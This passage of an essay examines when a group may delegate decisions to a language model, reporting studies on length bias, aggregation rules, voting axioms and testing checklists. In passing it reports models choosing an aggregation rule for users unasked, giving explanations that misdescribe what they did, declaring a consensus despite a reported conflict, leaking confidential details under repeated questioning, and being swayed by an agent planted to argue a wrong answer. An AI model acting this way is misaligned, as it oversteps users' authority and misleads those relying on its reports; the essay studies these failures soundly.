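A larger study seems to contradict the result about length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models, including the frontier models of April 2026, and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every model). But they used answers written by chatbots, which differ in quality as well as length. If the longer answers were somewhat worse, a bias toward length might not show up in the correlation. Soumik's pairs are closer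 to what a group needs, but he had only 50, and his models date from 2024 and 2025. Neither study had a model choose between members of a group.

### How much of the change is noise?

Here is a worked example with invented numbers. A tester rewords one member's statement in each of 200 cases, making it longer without adding facts, and the decider's choice changes in 36 of them. In another 200 cases, the tester runs the identical prompt twice, and the choice changes in 20. The rates are 18 and 10 percent, so the excess is 8 points. The 95 percent interval for the excess is

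$$0.08 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{200} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} = 0.08 \pm 0.068,$$

or about 1 to 15 points.

Zero is outside the interval, so the tester may conclude that this rewording changes choices more often than rerunning does. The size of the effect remains unclear. An excess of 1 point would hardly matter, while an excess of 15 points would be serious. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many cases.

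The tester cannot yet conclude that length caused the excess, because a model's answers can also change when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9 percent of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1 percent of the answers, so the first figure alone does not show gender bias. They also reexamined an earlier study of how two Llama models respond to changes in a patient's gender or writing style. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than rerunning the model did, but 12 of those 14 did not produce significantly more than a neutral paraphrase.

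So the tester needs a third set of cases with neutral rewording. The rewording should alter about as much text as the padding does, because Yang and colleagues found that a paraphrase changes more answers when it replaces more words. Suppose neutral rewording changes 32 of another 200 choices, or 16 percent. The rate for padding is then only 2 points higher, with an interval from about −5 to 9, so the test does not show whether length matters.

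A single paraphrase may also change the results unusually much or unusually little. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) therefore compares an edit with a set of rewordings that keep the meaning the same. If the decider picks South in 60 to 75 percent of runs, depending on the rewording, a padded version that yields 70 percent is within the normal variation.

Counting changes also doesn't show whom they help. Suppose 27 of the 36 changes favored the member whose statement grew longer and 9 went against her. Rerun noise alone would push equally often in both directions and would produce a split this uneven only about once in 250 tests, so this would be good evidence that the longer version helps. The tester could also check whether neutral rewording produces the same tilt. If the split were 19 to 17, the decider would be erratic without favoring anyone. A group might reject the decider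 in either case, but only in the first would it be unfair to people who write briefly.

Counting changed answers can also miss a bias. Yang and colleagues had a model decide whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Making the subject female changed only 0.7 percent more answers than a paraphrase did, but it cut the model's odds of "professor" by about 40 percent. Most of the biographies were so clear that the answer stayed the same. The tester should therefore include close cases and compare the probabilities the model gives to each office. If those aren't available, the tester should compare the share of 20 runs in which the model names South.

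Testing many features produces false alarms, so Yang and colleagues, who ran tests in groups of twelve, required a p-value below about 0.004 instead of the usual 0.05. The 8-point excess in the invented example has a p-value of about 0.02, which would be significant if it came from a single planned test but not if it were the strongest result of twelve.

A decider can give consistent verdicts and still be unfair. One that always sided with whoever wrote first, for example, would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found two models that almost always repeated their own verdicts but clearly favored answers in one position. The tester should therefore shuffle the statements and treat their order as another inadmissible feature.

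If the decider writes a policy instead of naming an office, almost every run will be worded differently. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) handles this by turning each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how far an edit shifts the outputs and tests whether the shift exceeds their normal variation.

### Which agents get their way?

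*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested influence in 5,947 discussions between AI agents. Each agent interviewed a simulated person, then represented that person in a debate about dividing a budget among four priorities, such as rules on consent and limits on surveillance. After each round, another model, the Policy Writer, drafted a budget, and its last draft became the final budget.

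The researchers randomly varied the instructions that each simulated person gave their agent. These set how long the agent's messages should be, from 5 to 100 words, how cooperative it should be, and whether it should argue from logic or from personal stories and emotion. Some people also told their agents to ask for exact percentages, or to exaggerate them. The researchers also randomized the speaking order and the model behind each agent.

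They measured influence as the overlap between the budget a person wanted and the final one. If someone wants to split the money 60, 20, 10 and 10, and the group settles on 40, 30, 15 and 15, the two budgets overlap by 80 points out of 100.

Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the four other models, and Mistral Large had less. Arguing from logic rather than from stories made no significant difference. A second experiment with 6,000 discussions, in which all the agents were Gemini models, confirmed the effects of the instructions and the speaking order. The table shows the sizes of these effects in the second experiment.

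| Change | Effect on overlap, in points |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | +0.34 |
| Asking for the person's true percentages | +2.45 |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages | +2.12 |
| Speaking one place later | +0.44 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | +1.28 |

These effects look small, as does the benefit of being represented at all. The final budget overlapped by 75.0 points with the wishes of a person whose agent took part. Other groups' budgets on the same topic overlapped with that person's wishes by 68.8 points, so taking part added 6.2 points. If the effect of length is linear, going from 5 words to 100 adds about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of taking part.

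Exaggerating worked better than giving no numbers. Compared with giving honest numbers, it did significantly worse in the main experiment and about equally well in the Gemini experiment. This is more encouraging than the theory of exaggeration would suggest, but it covers only one crude tactic, in which someone who wanted 60 percent for a priority and saw 40 in the draft told her agent to demand 100. A subtler exaggeration might work better.

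Some of these effects are fair. A 100-word message has room for reasons that don't fit into 5 words, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of padding. Exact percentages help a model write a budget. An uncooperative agent makes fewer concessions, so it differs in bargaining as much as in tone. The advantages from speaking late or having a better model are harder to defend.

### One long argument against four short ones

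In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that reads five other agents' answers to a multiple-choice question and then gives its own. To test the effect of length, they told one of the five to argue for a wrong answer, using between one sentence and three paragraphs.

The effect was largest on questions about a short story that contained the answer. When the wrong argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of the larger of two Qwen2.5 models fell from 81 to 72 percent in the gender category and from 91 to 81 percent in the race category. In one story, the only two people at a crisis center are a man who has just started counseling and a woman who is an experienced therapist. Asked who provides counseling, the model answered that there wasn't enough information,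 repeating the claim of a five-sentence argument instead of the shorter answers, which were correct.

The smaller model's accuracy in the gender category fell by about 3 points, from 77 to 74 percent, when the agent arguing for the wrong answer wrote at length. Adding a second agent who argued for the wrong answer in one sentence lowered accuracy by about as much. For that model, writing at length had roughly the same effect as an extra vote, which anonymity is supposed to prevent. For the larger model, adding the second agent did more harm than the extra paragraphs, lowering accuracy by 16 points.

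Length mattered much less in other tests. On difficult exam questions, accuracy usually fell by less than 2 points. When the story didn't contain the answer and the right response was to say so, the larger model was hardly affected. Three paragraphs also have room for more arguments than one sentence, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of padding either.

Skillful persuasion had some effect of its own. When three of the five agents argued for a wrong answer, the smaller model did worse if a more capable model had written their arguments. Appeals to expertise, logic or emotion lowered the larger model's score by up to 7 points on stories that didn't contain the answer, but made no difference on those that did.

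Both studies give a group good reason to test whether length and forcefulness sway its decider, but neither provides a number the group could use instead of its own test. In the first study, agents talk to each other, so a long message might sway the other agents, the Policy Writer or both. A decider that reads three statements once has no other agents to sway, though length might still sway the decider itself. Ko and colleagues' setup is closer to what a group would use, because their agents don't converse and one model reads five texts and decides. But its questions have right answers, one of the writers is trying to mislead, and the length results come from two small, older models.

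A group can also limit the influence of length in advance by having a model rate each text separately and then combining the ratings. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions* (Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues, 2026) does this with restaurant reviews. A long review can't score above the top of the scale or draw the model's attention away from a short one. If every review counts equally, somebody who writes three still counts three times, so the system should average each person's reviews first. But a model that reads statements one at a time can't combine what they say, so it would never work out where the leak in North comes from.

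In their data, rerunning the model rarely changed the winning restaurant, but drawing a different sample of reviewers often did. With ten runs per review, the model's randomness added at most 4.3 percent as much variance to the winner's lead as the choice of reviewers did. For a large group, then, the result may depend far more on who writes a statement than on randomness in the model.

### When some members write better than others

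A decider could pass all of these tests and still favor people who write well. The pairs hold the reasons fixed, but in real statements people who write well also give more reasons. Ana might mention the commute, the parking and the rent, while Ben, who dislikes writing, puts "North is fine". Even a decider that ignores style completely has more reasons to consider from Ana, whereas a ballot would count their votes equally.

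This complaint is older than language models. Anthis and colleagues cite critics, including the political theorists Lynn Sanders (in 1997) and Iris Marion Young, who observe that real deliberation reflects society's inequalities of power, status and information, and so favors some speakers over others.

Models might reduce the advantage. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that they can help members of marginalized groups express their needs and experiences in a form that officials understand. The experiments with agents offer some support for this, since arguing from personal stories worked about as well as arguing from logic. But models wrote all the messages, so the personal stories were fluent too.

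When a model writes for people, it can leave out their experiences. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that people and models wrote on proposed US regulations. Claims based on experience made up 5.8 percent of the people's claims and 0.8 percent of the models', while claims about procedure made up 16 percent and 60 percent. The models' comments agreed most with those from government and industry, who already write that way. Rewriting Chloe's statement in this style might turn her account of being stuck at the foot of the stairs into a request for compliance with accessibility standards. The decider would then know less about what is at stake for her.

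Agents can also create a new inequality. If members bring their own agents, a member whose agent uses a better model may get her way more often, as people represented by Claude did. The group should at least give everyone the same model.

Asking questions seems safer than rewriting. The agents in Anthis and colleagues' study began with an open question and then asked two more, one at a time, about what the person had just said. A decider could do the same and keep the answers in the member's own words. If Chloe writes "South, if that's all right with everyone", the decider could ask her what a working day in North would be like. If asked, Ben might give reasons too, or he might really not mind.

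However, people may want more than a good interview. In the same study, 746 participants tried three ways of setting a budget. On average, they rated their satisfaction 6.1 out of 10 when a single model interviewed them and then decided alone, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves. Of the three, the single model is closest to the decider in the office.

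Questions can introduce their own bias if the decider probes some members' reasons but accepts others' without question. The decider should therefore ask everyone the same number of questions, and answering should be optional. The tester can add pairs of cases where Chloe mentions the lift in her statement in one case and brings it up only when asked in the other. The decider should choose the same office in both.

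## Setting the minimum conditions before a group delegates

Even an AI that ignores the length and tone of the statements may follow a rule that the group never chose. Suppose two people rate five options from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The sum rule picks C and the worst-off rule picks D. A vote between C and D would tie, because each person prefers a different one. If the two people haven't agreed on a rule, a model that picks either option also chooses the rule for them.

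### Who chooses the rule?

These ratings come from *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, in which the independent researcher Yuxuan Du gave 2,000 such profiles to three models. Half contained random ratings, and half film ratings from pairs of real people. In 1,200 of the profiles, the sum rule and the worst-off rule picked different options.

Du presented every profile with three different requests and collected 18,000 responses. In one request, Du asked only for a recommendation. In another, Du told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different options. In the third, Du let the model choose a reasonable approach and asked for a brief explanation. The table gives percentages for the profiles on which the two rules disagree.

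| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named an option when nobody mentioned the rule | 93.3 | 97.9 | 96.1 |
| Named an option when users kept the choice of rule | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Named an option when users left the rule to the model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Matched the sum rule: random ratings, rule not mentioned | 95.5 | 43.9 | 59.2 |
| Matched the sum rule: film ratings, rule not mentioned | 55.6 | 26.9 | 60.9 |
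| Matched the sum rule: random ratings, rule left to the model | 79.2 | 52.8 | 81.0 |
| Matched the sum rule: film ratings, rule left to the model | 58.3 | 40.5 | 86.0 |

The last four rows cover only responses that named an option, and nearly all the other choices matched the worst-off rule.

The models almost always settled the question themselves unless told not to. With that instruction, they explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. Even then, when both people had the same favorite, GPT named it every time, Claude in 98.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 82.8 percent.

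A group that leaves the rule to the model can't know in advance how it will decide. For the ratings above, GPT and Qwen picked C and Claude picked D. A group that tested GPT on random ratings without naming a rule would conclude that GPT follows the sum rule, but on films it does so only slightly more than half the time. When Du named either rule, all three models applied it correctly in 1,500 trials out of 1,500, so one sentence in the instructions would have removed the variation.

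However, Du's models read ten numbers rather than free text, and the study treats those numbers as being on a scale common to both people. A decider that works from written statements also has to estimate how much each person likes each option, and naming the rule doesn't make those estimates more accurate.

Smaller models also differ in the rules they seem to follow. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) gave four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters the ratings of 1,500 invented groups of four, without telling the models which rule to use. Three models' top-ten lists mostly resembled the sum rule's. Gemma 3's lists were usually closer to those of a rule that picks whatever gets the highest single rating, which can let one enthusiastic member decide the outcome.

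The models' explanations were a poor guide to what they had done. With 25 options, 74 percent of Gemma's explanations mentioned averaging, although the other rule fit its lists better, and 76 percent of Llama's mentioned popularity without defining it. With 75 options, 64 percent of Mistral's explanations mentioned diversity, although the options had no features apart from their ratings.

Naming the rule works less well for small models when there are many ratings. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, found that accuracy began to fall above 100 ratings, the number four people produce by rating 25 options. Ordinary software can add up any number of ratings, so a group that has both ratings and a rule has no reason to let a model do the arithmetic.

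### Express authority over the rule

Before a group delegates, it should say which rule the decider must follow or that the decider may choose one. People who are choosing lunch and don't want to discuss aggregation rules can still answer a plain question, such as "If we can't please everyone, should we go for the most satisfaction overall or make sure nobody is miserable?"

A more serious objection is that a group needs a rule to choose a rule. Once the two people in the example have seen the ratings, "You" will favor the worst-off rule and "Other" will favor the sum rule, so they disagree about the rule for the same reason they disagree about the option. It helps to ask them which rule they prefer before anyone rates the options.

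The model should also put its question about the rule to every member, or to someone they have all appointed. In Du's study, one user made the request, so the question went back to that user alone. If "You" answers it, D wins.

A group that reserves the choice of rule for itself should expect the AI to ask many questions. When the two people had different favorites but the sum rule and the worst-off rule agreed, GPT still named an option in only 1 percent of cases, compared with 20.3 percent for Qwen and 65.3 percent for Claude. Some of those questions were reasonable, since a third rule might have picked a different option, but a group that would accept either of Du's two rules should say so to avoid them.

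### Equal treatment and unanimous agreement

The minimum conditions should include text-level anonymity and neutrality, along with the list of admissible grounds that makes them effective. The ballot-level versions are too strong because they would forbid an exception for the missing lift.

Some groups want to treat people differently, for instance because one of them is paying. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on tasks such as handling conflicting instructions from a chief executive and an engineer, where the correct answer followed a fixed order of seniority. They add that real systems should assign authority through an explicit, auditable policy based on ownership, delegation or consent, because relying on seniority alone could reinforce existing imbalances of power. A group can do this by listing a role, such as payer, as an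 admissible ground. Whoever pays then gets extra say, and text-level anonymity still holds.

The Pareto principle needs a qualification too. The decider must choose an option that every member prefers, provided all members have seen the same relevant facts, such as what the roofer and the plumber said about the leak. The group still needs a separate constraint to protect outsiders, such as the food bank's users.

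A decider whose answers vary needs a stricter unanimity condition than the one in current use. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) requires only that an option everyone prefers be at least as probable as the one they like less. A decider choosing between two offices could therefore pick the one nobody wanted 49 percent of the time and still pass. For a unanimous group with shared facts, the acceptable rate of such choices is close to zero.

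### Can every member change the result?

Bachmann and colleagues want a guarantee that each stakeholder has a meaningful impact, which would rule out a decider that ignores everybody. One way to check is to go through all eight ways three people can vote between North and South and count how often switching one person's vote would change the result.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
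| Majority | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Majority, but Chloe can veto North | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Chloe has three votes | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Always South | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Under the veto, Ana's vote can change the result when Chloe votes for North and Ben votes for South. The condition therefore permits the veto and rules out the triple vote, even though both protect Chloe.

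The difference is smaller than it appears in the table, because Chloe will rarely vote for an office she can't enter. Ana and Ben then have no influence on this decision under either rule. That seems acceptable if they have some influence on the next one, so a group should apply the condition to all the decisions it plans to delegate, taken together.

In a group of a thousand, removing one person hardly ever changes the result, so a tester has to remove blocs instead. Removing fifty people with an unusual view should change the result about as much as removing fifty people with a common one. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports lower scores for minority opinions, which is a reason to make this comparison, since an average over all members could hide the gap.

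### When more support should help

*Monotonicity* means that a winning option must not lose because a voter moves it up in her ranking. *Positive involvement* means that a winning option must not lose because a new voter arrives who ranks it first. Neither condition implies the other, as Holliday and Pacuit (2021) point out in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*. For example, instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices, satisfies positive involvement but violates monotonicity.

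Under an ordinary voting procedure, an option can lose because more people rank it first. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) gives an example due to Hervé Moulin, adapted here to a choice of offices. Five colleagues vote first between North and East, and the winner then faces South. Two of them rank the offices North, East, South, two rank them East, South, North, and one ranks them South, North, East. North beats East by 3 to 2, and then South beats North by 3 to 2. Then two more people join, both ranking South first, East second and North last. East now beats North by 4 to 3 and then beats South, the previous winner, by 4 to 3.

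This gives South's supporters a reason not to vote, but Holliday and Pacuit think the fault would remain even if everyone always voted honestly, because the procedure counts the clearest possible support for South against South.

A written statement can support an option while also giving information that counts against it. Suppose Ben writes, "I'd like North, though I should mention that the boiler fails every winter." His statement may rightly lower North's chances. A tester can separate the effect of the fact from the effect of his vote by adding the fact first and the vote afterwards.

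| What the decider reads | Chance that it names North |
|---|---|
| Ana's and Chloe's statements | 60% |
| The same, plus a note about the boiler | 20% |
| The same, plus the note and Ben's vote for North | 30% |

A bare vote for an option must never make that option less likely, whatever facts the decider already has. The decider meets this requirement even though Ben's statement lowers North's chances by 30 points overall, because the boiler lowers them by 40 and his vote raises them by 10. If North's chances had ended at 15 percent, the decider would have counted Ben's support against the office he wants.

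The note has to be as credible as Ben's remark. People tend to believe someone who admits a fault in the option he prefers, so an anonymous note might reduce North's chances by less than Ben's remark does, and the tester would wrongly attribute the difference to Ben's vote. A line from the landlord confirming the fault would avoid this.

Failure rates can also look misleadingly low. Suppose a tester adds Ben's vote for North to 500 cases. The winner changes in 10 of them, and in 4 of those North goes from winning to losing. The rule fails in only 0.8 percent of all cases, but in 40 percent of the cases where his vote changed the winner. Holliday and Pacuit recommend this kind of comparison because most votes don't change the winner, and counting those cases makes every rule look good.

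*Participation* is the axiom that nobody may get a worse result by taking part, and it is stronger than positive involvement. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) writes it as $f(R) \succeq_i f(R_{-i})$ for every member $i$, where $R$ is the list of everyone's preferences and $R_{-i}$ is the same list without $i$'s. With two options the two axioms are equivalent, and a group should insist on participation.

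With more options, Holliday and Pacuit think participation is too strong a requirement. A voter who ranks four offices West, North, South, East supports North over South, but she also supports West over North. If West was the main threat to North, her vote can make North lose and South win. Moulin proved that with at least four options and enough voters, every rule that always names a single winner, and picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, sometimes gives voters a worse result than if they had not voted. Positive involvement is a safer minimum, since it requires only that a winning option still wins after someone who ranks it first joins the vote.

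When people submit written statements, even the two-option version should cover only their votes. Suppose commuting time is an admissible ground, and Ana writes that she prefers North because of the commute but works at home four days a week. The decider will reasonably give less weight to her ten minutes, so she might have done better not to mention working at home. Ben, too, could have kept quiet about the boiler. A decider can't prevent this without ignoring what people tell it. It can reduce the temptation by asking everyone directly whether they know of any problem with either office, since lying is harder than leaving something out.

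### Admitting ties and missing information

Models tend to answer even when people's preferences don't determine the answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models from 2025 a set of rankings and asked questions about them. Some questions could be answered from the rankings. For others, the correct response was that the rankings didn't determine the answer.

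In one kind of question, the models had to say which of two bundles a person would prefer, given only that person's ranking of single items. The ranking doesn't settle the answer, because a person might prefer their favorite item alone or twenty items they like less. All four models almost always chose the bundle with the best item, even against a bundle twenty times as large, and they seldom said they were making an assumption. Letting the models write code didn't help on these questions, because they wrote the same assumption into the program. The problem also persisted when the researchers expressed the preferences in ordinary language.

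Allowing models to answer "not enough information" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize more of the unanswerable questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose that option for questions that had an answer. A tester therefore needs pairs of cases, one complete and one with a necessary fact removed, and should count needless questions as well as unfounded answers. Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in scheduling. Llama 3 70B often scheduled a meeting before asking when everyone was free, and in one case it declared a consensus although a participant had explicitly reported a conflict.

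A group may object that it delegated the decision so that it wouldn't have to answer questions. It can limit the number of questions and set a default for when time runs out. If the votes tie, the decider should report the tie and have software choose randomly among the tied options, as the members agreed beforehand. Without such an agreement, the decider will break the tie in a way nobody can see.

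Stability on reruns is harder to judge. When Du repeated an identical request on 250 of the random profiles where the rules conflict, the choice changed in 8.0 percent of cases for GPT, 10.0 percent for Qwen and 20.4 percent for Claude. When the request described the options as restaurants, the choice changed in 15.2 percent of cases for GPT, 17.6 percent for Qwen and 20.0 percent for Claude.

Different patterns could produce a rate of 20.4 percent. If Claude were equally inconsistent on every profile, it would give its less common answer about 12 percent of the time. But it could also be choosing at random on 41 percent of the profiles and always giving the same answer on each of the rest. Random choices are harmless if the group has no reason to prefer either option on those profiles. A decider that always broke ties the same way would be worse, because it would always favor the same option.

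Instability is dangerous because whoever operates the model can rerun it until it gives the answer they want. If it names South in 20 percent of runs, an operator who runs it five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing South at least once, and can show the others only that answer. A group should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and keep a record of all of them. A simple solution is to run the model nine times and take the majority answer. An office that wins 80 percent of single runs would then win 98 percent of the time. If the runs split five to four, the decider should report a near tie instead of a winner.

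### A way to contest the result

A decider that passes every test will still sometimes misread people. If Chloe writes that she "can manage a few steps on a good day", the decider may wrongly conclude that North is accessible to her. She needs a way to correct such a mistake before the group signs a lease. Yang and colleagues also hold that users should be able to contest an assistant's decision.

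Everyone who loses has a reason to appeal, and persistent people who write well will make the best appeals. Allowing appeals would give these people back the advantage that the group tried to remove from the first round. The group can limit this advantage by accepting only complaints that the decider misread a statement, relied on a ground outside the agreed list, or misapplied the rule.

A person should settle the complaint, or the members should vote on it. Asking the model to reconsider just runs it again, and the answer may change for no reason. Whoever hears the complaint needs the statements, the ballots and the facts that the model took from them. The model's own explanation cannot replace these records, because such explanations matched the recommendations poorly in the study by Waterschoot and colleagues.

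That record may contain things members would rather not share. When Yang and colleagues had models guard confidential information over ten rounds of conversation, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100. A colleague who keeps asking why the decider chose South might eventually learn about Chloe's health. The group should decide beforehand who may see which parts of the record, and the decider can tell everyone else only the agreed ground for its choice.

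### Why not let a fixed rule decide?

All this testing is necessary because nobody knows in advance how a model will behave. A group can avoid most of it by keeping the ballot-level axioms and letting software apply a fixed rule. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) takes this approach with AI agents. After they debate a question, software averages the probabilities that they give to each answer:

$$P(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(y)$$

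Exchanging two agents leaves the sum unchanged, so the rule is anonymous. Renaming the answers only renames the results. If every agent thinks one answer is more likely than another, that answer has the higher average, and an agent who becomes more confident in an answer can't lower its score. These properties follow from addition, so no one has to test how often they hold.

Defenders of a fixed rule can still think that reasons matter. Ana and Ben can read about the missing lift before they vote, and may well change their votes. Reasons then affect the result by persuading the members, who remain responsible for it. Anyone can check the count, and padding a statement gives its writer no advantage unless it persuades a colleague. In the experiments by Chooi and colleagues, a voting rule found more common ground than a GPT model, which also supports this position, at least where people have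 ranked the options.

Chloe can reply that this leaves her dependent on her colleagues' goodwill. If they read her statement and still vote for North, the rule has been followed and she still can't get to her desk. A group that wants a fixed rule also has to choose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that different methods can pick different winners from the same ballots, and that small groups, such as friends choosing where to have dinner, often find it no easier to decide than a large electorate does.

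The best answer to Chloe is to exclude any office that a member can't use, and then count the votes. A model may help establish whether she can use North, but it plays no part in the count. Most groups with a short list of options and time to vote need nothing more elaborate. A decider with more freedom is easiest to justify when the group has to write a text or faces so many small decisions that nobody would vote on them.

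### Is informed consent enough?

One can also take the opposite view and drop the axioms altogether. Adults may settle a dispute by tossing a coin or asking a friend, and the friend's decisions don't have to satisfy monotonicity. On this view, if everyone understands and agrees that a model will decide, outsiders would be meddling by insisting on further conditions.

For choosing lunch, this is nearly right. It gets harder to defend as the decision becomes more important, partly because members can't easily find out what they're agreeing to. People who agree to a coin toss know the odds, but someone who agrees to let GPT-5.6 Sol combine two people's ratings doesn't know whether it will favor the sum rule 96 percent of the time or 56 percent. The model's explanation may not help, but members could learn the rate from the tests.

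If the manager proposes the model, Ben may agree only because he doesn't feel free to refuse. The agreement can also be spurious if everyone accepts the model only because they expect to win. And a majority can't consent on Chloe's behalf.

A sensible compromise lets members waive most of the conditions if every member agrees, can refuse without penalty, and can withdraw before the next decision. They can't waive the requirement for express authority, since they give that authority by agreeing. They also shouldn't waive the right to correct a misreading, because agreeing to have a model weigh their needs doesn't cover needs it wrongly attributes to them.

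### Two filled-in checklists

Six colleagues want a model to choose one of five restaurants for Friday's lunch. The thresholds in this checklist and the next are illustrative.

| Condition | What the colleagues agree | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the rule | Remove places where someone can't eat or can't get in, then pick the one that most people would be happy with | All six say yes |
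| Equal treatment | Only diet, access and a price limit count as grounds | At most 1 changed choice in 20 shuffles of names and order |
| Unanimity | If everyone has the same favorite and nobody reports a problem with it, they go there | No exceptions in 20 trials |
| Influence | Any diner can rule out a place on an agreed ground | Works in 20 of 20 trials |
| Bare support | One more person who is happy with a place can't hurt it | At most 1 failure in 20 trials |
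| Ties and gaps | One reminder to anyone who hasn't answered by 11:00, then a coin toss for ties | Reports at least 18 of 20 planted ties |
| Reruns | The first run counts | Same choice in at least 18 of 20 pairs of runs |
| Contest | Anyone can object before Ana books, and a show of hands settles it | 10 minutes |

Twenty trials are a weak test, because a decider that fails 14 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing all of them. That risk hardly matters if the result is a disappointing lunch, but anyone with a serious allergy should check with the restaurant and not rely on the model. The colleagues need to run these tests only once, not every Friday.

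Dividing a budget deserves more care. Suppose a housing cooperative of 100 households has $200,000 for repairs and improvements. Its members could ask a model to help design a rule, and then fix the rule before anyone votes. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) reports one such rule, which funds projects in order of the score

$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{share of voters who approve}}}{1 + \text{cost as a share of the budget}}$$

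for as long as the money lasts. A new laundry that 64 households approve, and that would cost $100,000, scores 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. A ramp that 36 households approve, and that would cost $20,000, scores 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, so the ramp comes first. One more approval can only move a project up the list, so bare support never costs a project its money. Members who find it odd that the less popular project comes first can see exactly why it does and can reject the formula before they use it.

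The cooperative then uses its decider only to list the facts in the households' comments and decide whether a project is necessary for safety or access. Necessary projects get money first.

| Condition | What the cooperative agrees | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the rule | A members' meeting adopts the formula and the list of grounds before anyone submits a project | Two thirds of those voting |
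| Equal treatment | Besides approvals, only cost, safety and access count | No failures in 300 shuffles of names and order |
| Unanimity | A project that every household approves gets money if the budget allows, once all have seen the surveyor's report | No exceptions |
| Influence | The tester removes blocs of ten households | Removing an unusual bloc moves at least half as much money as removing a typical one |
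| Bare support | An approval without new facts can't make the decider less likely to call a project necessary | No failures in 300 trials |
| Ties and gaps | The decider asks for missing costs and facts, and software draws lots between equal scores | Notices 95% of removed facts and asks needlessly in at most 5% of complete cases |
| Reruns | Nine runs, and the members vote on any project where the runs split 6 to 3 or closer | At least 98% of the money goes to the same projects in repeated tests |
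| Contest | Three members without a project of their own hear complaints, without the model | Two weeks before any money goes out |

Passing 300 trials without a failure is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent on cases like those in the test, so the trials must include comments from people with disabilities, people who write little, and people whose first language isn't the cooperative's. If the provider replaces the model, the cooperative has to run the trials again.
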